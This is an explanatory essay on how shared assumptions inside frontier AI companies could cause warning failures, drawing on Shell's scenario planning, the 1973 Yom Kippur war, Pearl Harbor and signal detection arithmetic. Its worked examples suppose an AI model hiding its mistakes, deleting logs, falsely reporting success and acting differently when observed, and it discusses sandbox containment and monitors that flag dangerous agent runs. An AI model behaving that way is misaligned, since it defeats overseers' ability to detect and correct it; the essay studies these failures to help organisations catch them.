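# How shared assumptions inside frontier AI companies could produce warning failures

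## Official futures, strategic surprise and warning failure

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They plan years ahead, ordering computing capacity, hiring safety researchers and writing rules for models that do not exist yet. These plans depend on beliefs about how fast AI will improve, who might misuse it and what competitors will do. Scenario planners, who help organisations consider several possible futures, use the term "official future" for the single future that an organisation's plans take for granted.

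When an official future is wrong, an organisation can be surprised by something it already had evidence of. Scholars of military intelligence have studied such surprises for decades, in cases such as Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, and oil companies and insurers have tried to guard against them. The main concepts come from those fields. Applying them to AI companies relies on an imperfect analogy, because AI companies can run experiments on the thing they fear, which spy agencies usually can't do.

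### The picture behind the plan

Scearce and Fulton (2004), in *What If?*, a guide to scenario planning for nonprofits, define the official future as the explicit statement of shared beliefs about the outside world that an organisation implicitly expects to come true. That definition requires someone to have written the beliefs down. A looser one is more useful to outside observers: an organisation has an official future if its plans assume one, written down or not. Scearce and Fulton add that strongly mission-driven organisations are especially likely to hold deep beliefs about the future that may be at odds with how the world is changing.

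*How Ghost Scenarios Haunt Strategy Execution* (Lang and Ramírez, 2024) describes a similar idea, the "ghost scenario", which is a set of unexamined assumptions about the future within a strategy. Its example is the British railway network in July 2022, when air temperatures passed 40°C for the first time on record, rails bent in the heat and operators cancelled trains. Engineers had designed the track on the assumption that the climate would stay as it was, and nobody had needed to argue for it.

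Ghost scenarios and official futures overlap but are not the same. A ghost scenario is unexamined by definition, whereas a company can write down, debate and endorse its official future and still consider only one possibility. A chief executive who publishes a forecast of AI progress has stated part of an official future, but whatever the forecast leaves out may include a ghost scenario. Lang and Ramírez point out that even war games, which are meant to challenge a strategy, usually vary competitors' moves while keeping the background fixed.

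The standard example of an official future is Royal Dutch/Shell before the oil shock of 1973. In the late 1960s the company used a planning system that looked six years ahead. Wack, who ran Shell's business environment planning from 1971, writes in *Scenarios* (1985) that managers had unconsciously designed the system for a world of "more of the same". The prevailing view was that Shell should keep exploring, building refineries, ordering tankers and expanding its markets. Wack's team had reasons to doubt this view. Demand was growing quickly, spare production capacity was about to run out, and some of the countries with the largest reserves already earned more from oil than they could usefully spend, which gave them good reason to leave it in the ground.

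In September 1972 the planners showed top management a group of scenarios that contained a serious supply disruption. Beside it they set a second group in which enough oil somehow turned up, and one of these became known as the "three-miracles" scenario, because business as usual needed three very unlikely things to happen together:

- Explorers would have to find very large reserves in every oil province at once. Shell's own exploration staff put the chance at about 30 percent for each province taken singly, and very low for all of them together.
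- The producing countries would have to pump as much as consumers wanted, and put the surplus money in banks where inflation would erode it.
- No war, accident or unexpected peak in demand could occur, because no spare capacity would remain to deal with one.

Wack reports that this got management's attention because it undermined assumptions many of them had chosen to rely on. But some months later, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. That figure deserves some trust because it reflects poorly on Wack's own method. He argued that managers act on a mental model of the business, so a report that doesn't change the model won't change their behaviour. Writers disagree about how much the scenarios helped. Harvard Business Review (2013) credits the planners with having to some extent envisioned the crises of the decade, while Andersson (2020),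 in *Ghost in a Shell*, a history based on Shell's scenario archive, sees hyperbole and "mythologization" in the success story.

### Surprise, warning and the ways warning fails

*Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025), a study of how to judge warnings, describes strategic surprises as significant, unforeseen events that disrupt the status quo. A narrower definition is useful for an organisation with plans, in which a strategic surprise is an event that overturns the assumptions behind the plans, rather than one that merely arrives early or late. Shell's planners, for example, expected the disruption in 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation, but it came in the autumn of 1973. It was a strategic surprise for a manager still ordering tankers for an expanding market, while a manager who had prepared for it was wrong only about the date.

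Ikani draws the same distinction between two kinds of warning. A strategic warning concerns an important emerging threat that calls for action, while a tactical warning gives the time, method, target or perpetrator of a particular event. Wack's team gave a strategic warning and a poor tactical one, which is probably the most that an AI company can hope for from its own forecasters.

A warning failure is harm that occurs because people did not gather evidence of a danger, did not recognise the danger or did not act on it. For example, an AI model might begin to hide its mistakes from the engineers who use it. If nobody logs what the model does, the company has not gathered the evidence. If an engineer reads the logs but files the behaviour as an ordinary bug, the company has the evidence but has not recognised the danger. If the engineer understands the danger and tells the executives, but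 they launch the model on schedule anyway, they have failed to act on it. The failure can also occur between recognition and action, when the engineer understands the danger but the message never reaches anyone with the power to delay the launch.

These cases need different remedies. Better logging won't help if an executive has already heard the warning and dismissed it. A Combating Terrorism Center analysis of Israel's failure to foresee the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 similarly separates the political leadership's strategic assumptions from the collection, analysis and distribution of intelligence.

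*In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016) introduces an essay in which Davis, a CIA analyst and teacher for half a century, offers a rough scorecard for assigning blame for unsound judgments. Analysts are to blame if the usual methods would have produced a sound judgment and they did not use those methods. Managers are to blame if better methods existed but other bureaucratic priorities crowded them out, and leaders are to blame if politics kept them out. If no available method would have worked, Davis says to "blame history".

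Ikani proposes grading a warning on three five-grade dimensions: how well analysts understood the threat, how well the warning travelled through the organisation, and how receptive the decision-makers were. Ikani objects to calling a warning simply a success or a failure because people tend to apply those labels once they know the outcome, and the labels hide where the process broke down.

| Grade | Analysis of the threat | Communication | Decision-makers' response |
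|---|---|---|---|
| Full success | Accurate | Effective | They accept the warning and have time to avert, reduce or deter the threat |
| Near success | Nearly complete, with minor errors | Minor delays, still in time to act | Some doubt about the right course, but good options remain |
| Moderate success or failure | Incomplete or partly wrong | Delay or confusion narrows the options | Some action, limited by bias or low receptivity |
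| Significant failure | Incomplete, inaccurate or vague | Too late for the full range of options | Little action, because of bias, competing interests or unclear responsibility |
| Complete failure | No meaningful warning in time | The warning does not get through in time | No understanding, no options or no agreement, so the response is late or absent |

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 shows why the dimensions need separate grades. American intelligence agencies described the coming invasion in great detail, and the Biden administration accepted the warning. Ikani counts this as a success even though the invasion went ahead, because a warning can only put leaders in a position to act. The French and German governments remained unconvinced by the same warnings, partly because they remembered the false intelligence about Iraq two decades earlier. The head of Germany's foreign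 intelligence service was in Kyiv when the attack began and had to leave by road.

Improving a warning on one dimension can also weaken it on another. An analyst who rushes a warning to senior staff has less time to check it, and one who simplifies it to persuade a busy executive may remove the doubts that made it accurate. A successful warning can also look like a false alarm afterwards, because the people who heeded it prevented the event. The presence or absence of a serious incident at an AI company therefore does not by itself prove whether warning failed or worked there.

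### Why some failure is inevitable

Betts's *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) makes the best-known argument that no reform will eliminate intelligence failure. Evidence is ambiguous and judgment ambivalent, so analysts cannot reach certainty, and the reforms organisations adopt after a disaster decay. Betts argued that major failures come mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and less often from analysts missing the relevant data. If he is right, reorganising the analysts addresses the smaller part of the problem.

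Betts was also sceptical of the usual remedies, such as worst-case analysis, devil's advocates and new incentives for analysts. Some take more time than leaders have. Others solve one problem but create another. For example, an agency that always plans for the worst case will spend heavily on dangers that never come.

Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, restates the position as a paradox in which accurate signals will always be in the system before a major failure, yet major failures will still happen. Because the signals are always there, every inquiry finds a memo that somebody should have read. Finding such a memo is therefore weak evidence of negligence, since an investigator could have found one in almost any organisation that suffered a surprise.

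Intelligence agencies study opponents who hide and deceive, and they can rarely repeat an observation. An AI company can record what its own model does and rerun a doubtful test the next day, so failures to gather or recognize evidence should be less common than in Betts's cases. But this access does not make leaders less likely to set aside a correct estimate, and competition between companies gives them a constant reason to do so.

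According to a review published by the CIA of his later book, *Enemies of Intelligence*, Betts wants policymakers to accept that an occasional disaster will happen. That is sensible when an organisation can survive its disasters and learn from them. Some staff at frontier AI companies believe the worst outcomes of their work could be irreversible. For them, Betts's conclusion is an argument for plans that still work when the warning fails.

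### What frontier AI companies do

Knowing how these companies build models helps show where warnings could arise and where they could get lost. Developers first train a model to predict text and other data from an enormous collection, then train it further by rewarding useful answers and completed tasks. They do not write its abilities in by hand, so they have to test the model to find out what it can do, and they sometimes find out late.

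The tests are called evaluations. Some measure ability, such as whether a model can find flaws in software or help with dangerous biology. Others measure conduct, such as whether it deceives its users. Many models now work as agents, carrying out long tasks with tools such as a computer or the internet. Developers therefore often test them in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep their actions from affecting outside systems.

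Staff commonly use a new model before its public release. For weeks or months, it may write the company's code and help with research, including research on the next model. The leading companies also publish safety frameworks, in which they state which abilities they would consider dangerous and what they will do when a model reaches them. These include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

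### Working back from a plan to its assumptions

Scearce and Fulton describe how an organisation can identify its own official future. Planners interview people inside it about what they think is certain and uncertain, and then ask what the existing strategy implies about the organisation's beliefs. They write a draft, show it to the people they interviewed, and test it on knowledgeable outsiders. An outsider can't do the interviews but can still ask what would have to be true for the strategy to make sense. Shell's planners asked much the same question when they listed the three miracles.

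Under a simplified version of the rules found in safety frameworks, a company tests a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it and adds safeguards if it finds any. This prevents serious harm only if several assumptions hold. The danger must begin with release, so that staff can safely use the model beforehand. The tests must show what the model can do, including with better tools than the testers had, and the sandbox must contain the model during testing. New abilities must arrive slowly enough for engineers to build the safeguards in time. Finally, someone with the authority to delay a launch must hear about a bad result and be willing to delay it, even in the week a competitor releases something better.

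Each of these beliefs might be reasonable. Together they suggest a possible official future in which progress is fairly gradual and the main danger comes from outside users. The next step is to look for evidence that the company does not hold these assumptions. If it also monitors how its own staff use unreleased models, it is spending money on a danger that the simple rule ignores, and an outsider should remove the assumption about outside users from the list. Companies sometimes publish some of their assumptions themselves, as Google DeepMind has done for its approach to safety.

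*A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, by Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, gives some reason to think that a company's assumptions can be identified from its documents. At Unum Limited, a British insurer, planners drew up a list of assumptions from strategy documents, board minutes and company announcements. At Fazer, a Finnish food company, they interviewed senior managers and arrived at 15 assumptions that everyone agreed the business held. They found, for example, that the team had been treating climate change mainly as a matter of cutting emissions and had thought much less about how it would affect the crops the company buys. But the planners had inside access at both firms, and at Unum senior management checked the list before anyone relied on it, which nobody does for a list drawn up by an outsider.

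More fundamentally, the method identifies what a plan requires, which may differ from what anyone believes. Shell's business-as-usual plan needed three miracles, and probably no manager believed in all of them. People follow plans they privately doubt because the alternative costs too much or because two factions could agree on nothing else. Public documents may also be meant to persuade. Andersson argues that Shell meant its scenarios partly to persuade governments and the public, as well as its own managers, that multinational oil companies had a lasting role. An AI company's statements about the future likewise reach investors, regulators and possible recruits, and may be attempts to shape events as much as to predict them.

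A plan that fails whenever progress is sudden will fail regardless of what the people who wrote it believed. But staff beliefs matter a great deal for distinguishing kinds of warning failure. A company that never imagined sudden progress has failed to recognise a danger, while a company whose staff expected it and kept the old plan has failed to act. Public plans look the same in both cases. The most direct way to distinguish them would be an anonymous survey asking staff what they expect and what they think their employer's plans assume. Without one, an outsider can identify what a plan assumes but can't tell who believed it.

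## How a shared assumption filters new evidence

People can hold a wrong belief about the future for years while receiving evidence against it. Usually the belief predicts events well at first, so colleagues adopt it and newcomers learn it as background knowledge. It then affects which facts they collect and which reports they read closely. When a report contradicts the belief, they look for a way to interpret the report that fits the belief, and they will probably find one if the report is ambiguous.

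Two books about government intelligence describe this process in detail. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) applies laboratory research on perception to the work of CIA analysts. *Why Intelligence Fails* (Jervis, 2010) examines why the CIA was slow in 1978 to see that the Shah of Iran might fall, and why American and British agencies wrongly concluded before the 2003 war that Iraq had active weapons programmes. Neither book is about AI companies, where the evidence is much more limited.

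### What people expect to see

A mindset is the set of beliefs through which a person or group interprets new evidence. It consists largely of real knowledge. *Combating Mindset*, an essay by the CIA analyst Jack Davis, describes it as everything an analyst has learned about a subject, condensed into a framework for making judgments. Heuer argues that everyone needs one, because people receive far more information than they can process and need some prior idea of what matters.

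Mindsets form quickly and change slowly. In one experiment that Heuer describes, psychologists briefly flashed playing cards on a screen, including some black hearts and red spades. People identified the normal cards faster and more accurately. Once they knew about the altered cards, they got better at identifying them, but still not as good as they were with the normal ones. Knowing about a bias therefore gives only partial protection against it.

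In another experiment, researchers slowly brought blurred pictures of ordinary things, such as a fire hydrant or a dog on grass, into focus. People who started with a very blurred picture needed a sharper image to recognise it than people who started at a clearer stage. According to Heuer, they had already made a guess and interpreted each small improvement to fit it. An analyst who follows a problem from its earliest, vaguest stage might be at a similar disadvantage compared with someone who comes to it later.

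Heuer compiled the book from articles written for the CIA between 1978 and 1986. He says only that the blurred-picture result may carry over to analysts. People at work have colleagues, more time and reasons to care about the answer, which could make the effect weaker or stronger.

### Israel's Concept in 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about 2 p.m. on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. The Agranat Commission (1974), the official Israeli inquiry, placed most of the blame for the surprise on the heads of military intelligence. One reason it gave was their stubborn attachment to "the conception", now better known as the Concept, which had two premises:

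- Egypt would not start a war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel, especially at the main airfields, and so paralyse the Israeli air force.
- Syria would not launch an all-out attack unless Egypt attacked at the same time.

Together, these premises implied that Egypt would not attack because it did not yet have the aircraft, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. An officer who accepted this could conclude from Egypt's lack of aircraft alone that the Syrian forces massing near the front line were not there to invade.

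The premise about Syria held up, since the two countries did attack together, but the one about Egypt was out of date. In the essay that Bruce introduces, Davis explains that President Anwar Sadat planned to counter Israeli aircraft over the battlefield with Soviet-supplied anti-aircraft missiles. According to Jervis, Sadat also did not need a crushing victory. He only had to fight well enough to show the Israelis that they could not keep things as they were, and to draw the Americans in as mediators. With that aim and the missiles for cover, Egypt had much less need to destroy airfields deep inside Israel.

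In the days before the war, Israeli intelligence received numerous warning reports and saw that Egypt and Syria had deployed along the front lines on an unprecedented scale. Officers explained the Egyptian deployment as an exercise like earlier ones, and the Syrian deployment as defensive. Given these explanations, they did not see the warning reports as a reason to change their estimate.

Each explanation was possible. Egypt really had held such exercises, and it was pretending to hold another one to hide its preparations. Brookings' *The fog of certainty* (2017) says that Egypt and Syria successfully deceived Israel, but it attributes the failure largely to the Concept. The deception was easier because Israeli analysts already believed an attack was unlikely.

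On 5 October the officers' confidence began to weaken, but their summary still gave war a "low probability", and even "lower than low". At about 4.30 the next morning the director of military intelligence, Eliyahu Ze'ira, reported that war would begin at 6 p.m. It began at 2 p.m., so the army had less than ten hours to call up its reserves.

Ze'ira's mistake did much more damage because he had assured the army that he would give enough warning for an orderly call-up. Commanders built their defence plans on his word and had no detailed plan for the regular forces to hold off both enemies alone after a surprise. The Agranat Commission found no grounds for such an absolute assurance. Confidence in the Concept had also reduced the chance of collecting evidence against it, and the Commission criticised Ze'ira for not using additional measures that might have revealed important information.

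Military intelligence was the only body that produced an estimate, so the chief of staff, the defence minister and the prime minister all received the same view, and nobody else in government was well placed to correct it. Ze'ira had held his post for only a year and had inherited an established way of thinking. Arye Shalev, who ran the research department, testified that he had been prepared to reassess the Concept from time to time, but the commission found that his evaluations had never departed from it. Shalev may well have been sincere, since people who think of themselves as open-minded can still reach the same conclusion every time.

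The commission recommended removing both men and the chief of staff, David Elazar, from their posts, but did not hold the defence minister or the prime minister directly responsible. According to JTA's *Nation Stunned by Agranat Committee Report Many See Elazar As Scapegoat*, a news report from the time, many Israelis called this a whitewash. Israeli military intelligence later set up a unit to act as devil's advocate.

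Some writers dispute the explanation that the Concept caused the surprise. Oren, in *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War*, traces this explanation to the commission's five members and points out that planners need working assumptions. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War* puts more weight on political leaders, who believed that even the worst case could not be that bad. If so, a better estimate of the chance of war might have changed little, because leaders who expect to cope with a surprise attack have less reason to prepare for one. The commission's account of the estimates is better supported than its division of blame, because the commission could read what the officers had written before the war.

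### What explaining away costs

Accepting an innocent explanation for one warning may do little harm, but the harm grows quickly when people explain away several in a row.

Suppose engineers at an AI company think there is a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that a new model is deliberately hiding its mistakes. They then see a deleted log, a false report of success and a change in behaviour when the model is under observation. Each of these three signals is five times as likely if the model is hiding its mistakes as if it is not, and the signals are independent, with no other shared cause. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, the engineers should multiply the odds by five for each signal. This raises the odds to 125 to 99, a probability of about 56%.

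Now suppose they find an innocent explanation each time and treat each signal as only 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't.

| Signals seen | Odds at full weight | Probability | Odds after explaining away | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One | 5 to 99 | 4.8% | 1.5 to 99 | 1.5% |
| Two | 25 to 99 | 20% | 2.25 to 99 | 2.2% |
| Three | 125 to 99 | 56% | 3.4 to 99 | 3.3% |

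After seeing the same three signals, one group of engineers thinks the danger is more likely than not, while the other thinks it is remote. The second group would need twelve such signals to become as worried as the first is after three.

A plausible excuse is enough to produce this gap. Suppose a signal appears half the time when a model is hiding its mistakes and a tenth of the time when it isn't. If an engineer decides that ordinary bugs would produce the signal a third of the time, its likelihood ratio falls from 5 to 1.5.

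The engineer will sometimes be right, because models do have bugs, just as armies do hold exercises. The mistake is to base the figure of a third on the belief that the model is safe, rather than on a record of how often bugs have caused this pattern before. Israeli officers had a record of Egyptian exercises, but the deployment in October 1973 was larger than anything in it. Giving every signal full weight can also mislead. If one faulty logging program produced all three signals, they should count as roughly one, and the probability would be about 5%.

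Analysts can also fail to add up the evidence, even when they explain none of it away. An American review of the 1973 failure, which Heuer quotes, found that analysts often worked from "the day's take", comparing it hastily with what had arrived the day before. In the example, an engineer who starts each morning at odds of 1 to 99 will reach about 5% on the day of each signal and never get higher. For this reason, Heuer recommends that organisations periodically re-examine important questions from the ground up.

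CIA analysts made much the same mistake as the Israelis in 1973. Hours after Henry Kissinger had learned that war had started, they told him it was unlikely. In the essay introduced by Bruce, Davis reports how a supervisor of the CIA's military analysts explained the mistake a decade later. The analysts had decided not to panic until they saw "X". When X happened, they decided to wait for "Y", and after Y they did not want to get ahead of the Israelis until they saw "Z". By then the war was under way. This is one man's recollection, but a written threshold could have exposed the failure he describes, because his colleagues would have seen the threshold change.

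### Beliefs that fail too late

Some beliefs give no early sign that they are wrong. In 1978 CIA analysts thought that the Shah of Iran was a decisive ruler who would use massive force if protests seriously threatened him. Because he had not done so, they concluded that the protests were under control. Jervis, who investigated the case for the CIA the following year, does not think this was foolish, since revolutions rarely succeed against effective security forces. But the analysts could discover their mistake only once the crisis had become very severe, and they did not realise that they would get no earlier warning.

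They also did not know that the Shah had cancer. Jervis suspects that the Shah avoided a crackdown partly because it would have strengthened the army and left his son, whom he expected to succeed him soon, under its control.

The American intelligence estimate of October 2002 on Iraq shows how missing evidence can come to support a belief. In it, the agencies judged that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding his nuclear programme. Analysts knew they were seeing less evidence than full weapons programmes would produce, and they attributed the gap to concealment. They had good reason to suspect it, because Iraq had hidden much of its weapons work before the 1991 Gulf War and the agencies had badly underestimated that work. In one memo, the CIA interpreted years of fruitless searches by United Nations inspectors as a sign that production units were "well hidden".

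An unsuccessful search should have made the analysts at least slightly less confident. Even if inspectors had an 80% chance of missing a well-hidden programme, they were certain to find nothing if no programme existed. Each independent search that failed should therefore have cut the odds that there was a programme by a fifth.

Yet Jervis concludes that careful analysts would probably still have been wrong about Iraq. Saddam had used chemical weapons, had money and skilled technicians, and obstructed inspectors even though this did his country great harm. The truth was much stranger, because Saddam had no active programmes but wanted Iran to think he might. His scientists would not account for some missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of his palaces and feared his anger. Jervis thinks the analysts should have reached much the same conclusion with far less certainty, and made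 clear how much of it rested on Saddam's past behaviour.

They failed to do so partly because they counted the same belief twice. According to Davis, a CIA weapons analyst later acknowledged accepting as "given" that the regime had such weapons. Specialists who start from that assumption will tend to read an ambiguous purchase as part of a weapons programme. Their colleagues may then treat the purchase as new evidence of the programme, although the specialists read it that way only because they already believed the programme existed.

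Jervis warns that studying only failures cannot prove what caused them, because analysts may reason the same way when they succeed. The Iranian and Iraqi cases show how an assumption can survive contrary evidence, but not how often this happens.

### Why a shared view lasts

Beyond individual psychology, organisations give people reasons to keep a shared assumption, even when some of them privately doubt it.

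The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who cannot communicate often coordinate by choosing whatever stands out, a quality known as salience. Two strangers who must meet in a city but haven't agreed where might both go to the main railway station. In one model from intelligence studies, organisations acquire a mindset in a similar way, because a prominent assumption lets many people do compatible work without constant discussion. At an AI company, the people ordering chips, hiring staff and designing tests all need some idea of how capable the next model will be. If the chief executive has given a forecast, it is the obvious one to use. Anyone who plans on a different forecast risks producing work that doesn't fit with everyone else's.

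In the model, these short-term benefits gradually bias what evidence the organisation collects, how it analyses the results and how its leaders respond. The bias is most dangerous in a "pleasant attractor", the model's term for a state in which the existing strategy works well enough and the alternatives look uncertain or expensive. The view can then last without anyone suppressing dissent, because people have little reason to pursue an alternative while things are going well.

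The model fits nineteen historical cases, which include both successes and failures, so the test is more informative than one based only on disasters. But the sample is small, and it is hard to judge whether an organisation was complacent without being influenced by knowing what happened to it next.

### Why AI company staff might converge

Several features of frontier AI companies could produce this kind of shared view, though much of the case is conjecture. Selective hiring has the most direct testimony, but that comes mainly from one insider. An OpenAI employee has written publicly that many people who worry about human extinction from AI refuse to join the company. Some of those who do join leave because of stress or because they feel sidelined. If that is typical, the remaining staff will on average be less worried than the full pool of people qualified for their jobs, even if no manager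 rejects an applicant for being worried.

The same employee gives a reason to doubt that the company has a single mindset. OpenAI has roughly doubled in size every year, and people arriving from companies such as Google and Amazon bring their old working cultures. Most staff reportedly have no strong beliefs about where their work is leading. But an official future requires only that the people who write the plans share a belief, not that everyone does. Indifference among other staff might even protect it, because few of them would bother to argue.

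Shared access to unreleased models and unpublished results could have a similar effect. This access should often make staff better informed than outsiders, but it may also lead them to mistake agreement among themselves for independent confirmation. If a hundred colleagues agree because they have all seen the same graph, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the graph itself. Nobody has published a study of whether this happens at AI companies.

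AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares or similar stakes in the company, which gives those employees a reason to hope that progress will be fast and that no danger will delay a launch. It is unclear whether this changes what they believe. Heuer argues that expectations affect what people perceive more than wishes do, and he doubts that wishful thinking exists as a separate tendency. Jervis is more willing to believe that people come to accept improbable things because they need to.

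Jervis's study of Iran suggests a way to test whether equity shapes what AI company staff believe. He asked whether American analysts had missed the danger because their government depended on the Shah. If so, journalists and diplomats from countries with less at stake should have noticed it sooner, and on the whole they did not. For AI, researchers could show the same unpublished results to company staff and to outside researchers with no equity, and ask both groups what they expect to happen next. If the answers matched, equity would probably not be the main cause of the staff's beliefs.

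The past success of scaling is probably the most powerful influence. Scaling means making models more capable by training larger ones with more data and computing power. In 2020 OpenAI researchers reported that language models' prediction errors fell smoothly and predictably with scale. Companies then spent far more on training, and the models kept improving. This improvement is a matter of public record. It may also make staff overconfident about other matters, but that is an inference from the intelligence cases, in which a mindset usually began with a run of good predictions.

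### When a strong mindset is right

That record also supports an objection. People who believed in scaling had to ignore repeated predictions that it was about to stop working, and so far they have mostly been right to do so. If they had reconsidered the whole approach after each disappointing result, they might have abandoned it. Similarly, Jervis notes that when an experiment appears to contradict a basic physical law, scientists usually throw out the result and are usually correct.

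Jervis, following Betts, says that people who become more imaginative about strange cases will make more mistakes about ordinary ones. Davis compares analysis based on a mindset to a nuclear power station, which is very productive between meltdowns. He proposes adding safeguards to this kind of analysis rather than abandoning it. An AI company that treated every odd test result as a possible catastrophe would learn very little from its tests.

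But the success of scaling supports the fairly narrow belief that more computing power, more data and larger models will produce more capable AI. It is not evidence that safeguards will improve at the same rate, that new abilities will arrive gradually or that a sandbox will contain a more capable model. Staff may extend their confidence in scaling to these other beliefs because they all appear in the same plan. Israel's army made a similar mistake when it relied on Ze'ira's assurance of timely warning, which the commission found had no basis.

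A company can keep its confidence in scaling and still ask what would show each related belief to be false, and whether that evidence would arrive in time. One such belief is that if a model were dangerous, the company's tests would have revealed it. This belief has the same weakness as the CIA's belief about the Shah, because clean results would reassure the company until an accident happened. Unlike the CIA, the company can test its belief early. One team can train a model to hide a particular ability and give it to evaluators who have not been told what to look for. If they miss the ability, the company will know to trust its next clean result less.

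## How real warnings are lost among false alarms

People with no fixed idea of the future can still miss a real warning, because it arrives among many false alarms. Scholars of intelligence call evidence of a real danger "signal" and the irrelevant or misleading evidence around it "noise." Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), a study of Japan's attack on the American naval base in Hawaii, introduced both terms to the field.

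### What Washington knew before Pearl Harbor

The attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941 killed more than 2,400 people, according to the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*. It surprised a government that knew a great deal about Japan. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *The Intractability of Strategic Surprise* (1996) lists the sources Wohlstetter found. American codebreakers could read Japan's most important diplomatic code and had some success with the codes of its agents in American ports. The Navy analysed the pattern of Japanese naval radio traffic. The embassy in Tokyo, British intelligence and several newspaper correspondents sent good reports on Japanese politics. Wohlstetter concluded that the United States had never before had such a complete intelligence picture of an enemy.

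She blamed the surprise on the mass of other information officials were reading. In Washington, signals about Hawaii were mixed in with a vast number from the war in Europe. The prevailing view was that Japan would probably attack Siberia, and commanders in Hawaii worried more about sabotage than an air raid. Japan also hid some of its preparations and planted misleading evidence. The CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor* also mentions three earlier alerts, in June, July and October 1941, none of which was followed by an attack.

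Much of the evidence that now looks decisive was unclear at the time. Wohlstetter says that some supposed warnings of an air attack were "not merely ambiguous but occasionally inconsistent with such an attack" (reprinted in Zarate and Sokolski, *Nuclear Heuristics*, 2009).

Even an explicit warning could be ineffective. On 27 November General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, told General Walter Short in Hawaii that hostile action was possible at any moment and asked what measures he had taken. Short replied that he was on alert against sabotage. According to The New York Review of Books, Marshall failed to tell him he needed to do more.

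Events in the Philippines are harder to explain, because news of Pearl Harbor reached Manila nine or ten hours before Japanese aircraft struck there. American commanders still did not treat the news as a clear sign that they were next. They correctly believed that all six of Japan's large aircraft carriers were busy at Pearl Harbor, but they also wrongly believed that Japanese fighters could not reach the Philippines from Formosa, now Taiwan. Together, these beliefs implied that an immediate air attack was impossible.

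Wohlstetter distinguished between having a signal somewhere in the collected information, perceiving it as a warning, and getting someone to act on it. The commanders in Manila had the signal but did not perceive it as a warning. She thought that no reform would remove this kind of uncertainty, so military plans must work despite it. The CIA's reviewer, L. B. Kirkpatrick, was more hopeful and wrote that American intelligence had largely fixed the weaknesses she described. Within about a decade, the Egyptian and Syrian attack of 1973 surprised both American and Israeli analysts.

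### Whether good signals existed

Levite (1987), however, argued in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprise* that analysts had largely lacked good signals before Pearl Harbor, rather than overlooking a clear warning in the noise. He compared Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway in June 1942, when the US Navy anticipated a Japanese attack and defeated it.

Before Midway, American codebreakers had much better material. *The Battle of Midway* (Station Hypo, 2025) describes how the Navy's codebreaking unit in Hawaii redoubled its work on the main Japanese naval code after Pearl Harbor. The unit could still read only a small part of what it intercepted, but by the spring of 1942 its daily assessments of where Japanese forces were and what they intended pointed to a large operation in the central Pacific and the Aleutian Islands.

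In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, Dahl (2013) reached a similar conclusion from a larger set of failures and successes. He found that success depended more on precise tactical intelligence and leaders willing to act on it than on greater imagination or better analysis. According to a review from Air University Press, Dahl still partly blames leaders for Pearl Harbor because they responded poorly to the intelligence they had.

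The comparison with Midway is imperfect because the United States was already at war by June 1942. Nobody needed to be persuaded that Japan might attack, and commanders had good reason to listen to their codebreakers. Signals improved and leaders became more receptive at the same time, so it is difficult to say how much each change contributed.

Distinguishing strategic from tactical warning resolves much of the disagreement. The abundant signals Wohlstetter described showed that Japan was about to go to war, which gave Washington good strategic warning. The signals that Levite and Dahl find missing would have shown where and when. Wohlstetter herself acknowledged that none of the last-minute estimates included Pearl Harbor among the likely targets and that nobody knew the exact date or hour, so Washington's tactical warning was very poor.

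Levite's *How Was Israel Caught Off-Guard?* (2024) makes the same objection to explanations of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Levite writes that Israeli observers saw Hamas rehearsing and reported it widely. The rehearsals showed that Hamas was acquiring the ability to attack, but not that its leaders had decided to. In Levite's view, people who call such warnings adequate rarely have a benchmark, meaning a record of how often similar signs appeared when no attack followed.

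Even an organisation that has good signals must still sort them from the noise, and simple arithmetic shows how far sorting can go.

### Choosing when to raise the alarm

Signal detection theory describes how well an observer can tell signals from noise. It uses four quantities. The hit rate is the share of real dangers that set off an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that set one off. The threshold is how suspicious something must look before the alarm sounds. The base rate is the share of all cases that are real dangers.

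Suppose an AI company's agents carry out 100,000 tasks in a week, and 10 of them are dangerous. An automatic monitor gives each task a suspicion score and alerts a human reviewer if the score passes a threshold. With a low threshold, the monitor catches 90% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly flags 1% of the others. With a higher threshold, it catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.1%.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
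|---|---|---|
| Dangerous runs caught | 9 | 6 |
| Dangerous runs missed | 1 | 4 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 100 |
| Total alerts | about 1,009 | about 106 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.9% | 5.7% |

A monitor that catches 90% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless ones will still raise mostly false alerts if dangerous runs are rare enough. When harmless runs outnumber dangerous ones by about 10,000 to 1, the monitor would raise about 9 real alerts and 1,000 false ones in 100,000 runs, so more than 99% of its alerts would be false. If the base rate were higher, with 1,000 dangerous runs in the same 100,000, it would raise 900 real alerts and 990 false ones, and nearly half of its alerts would be real.

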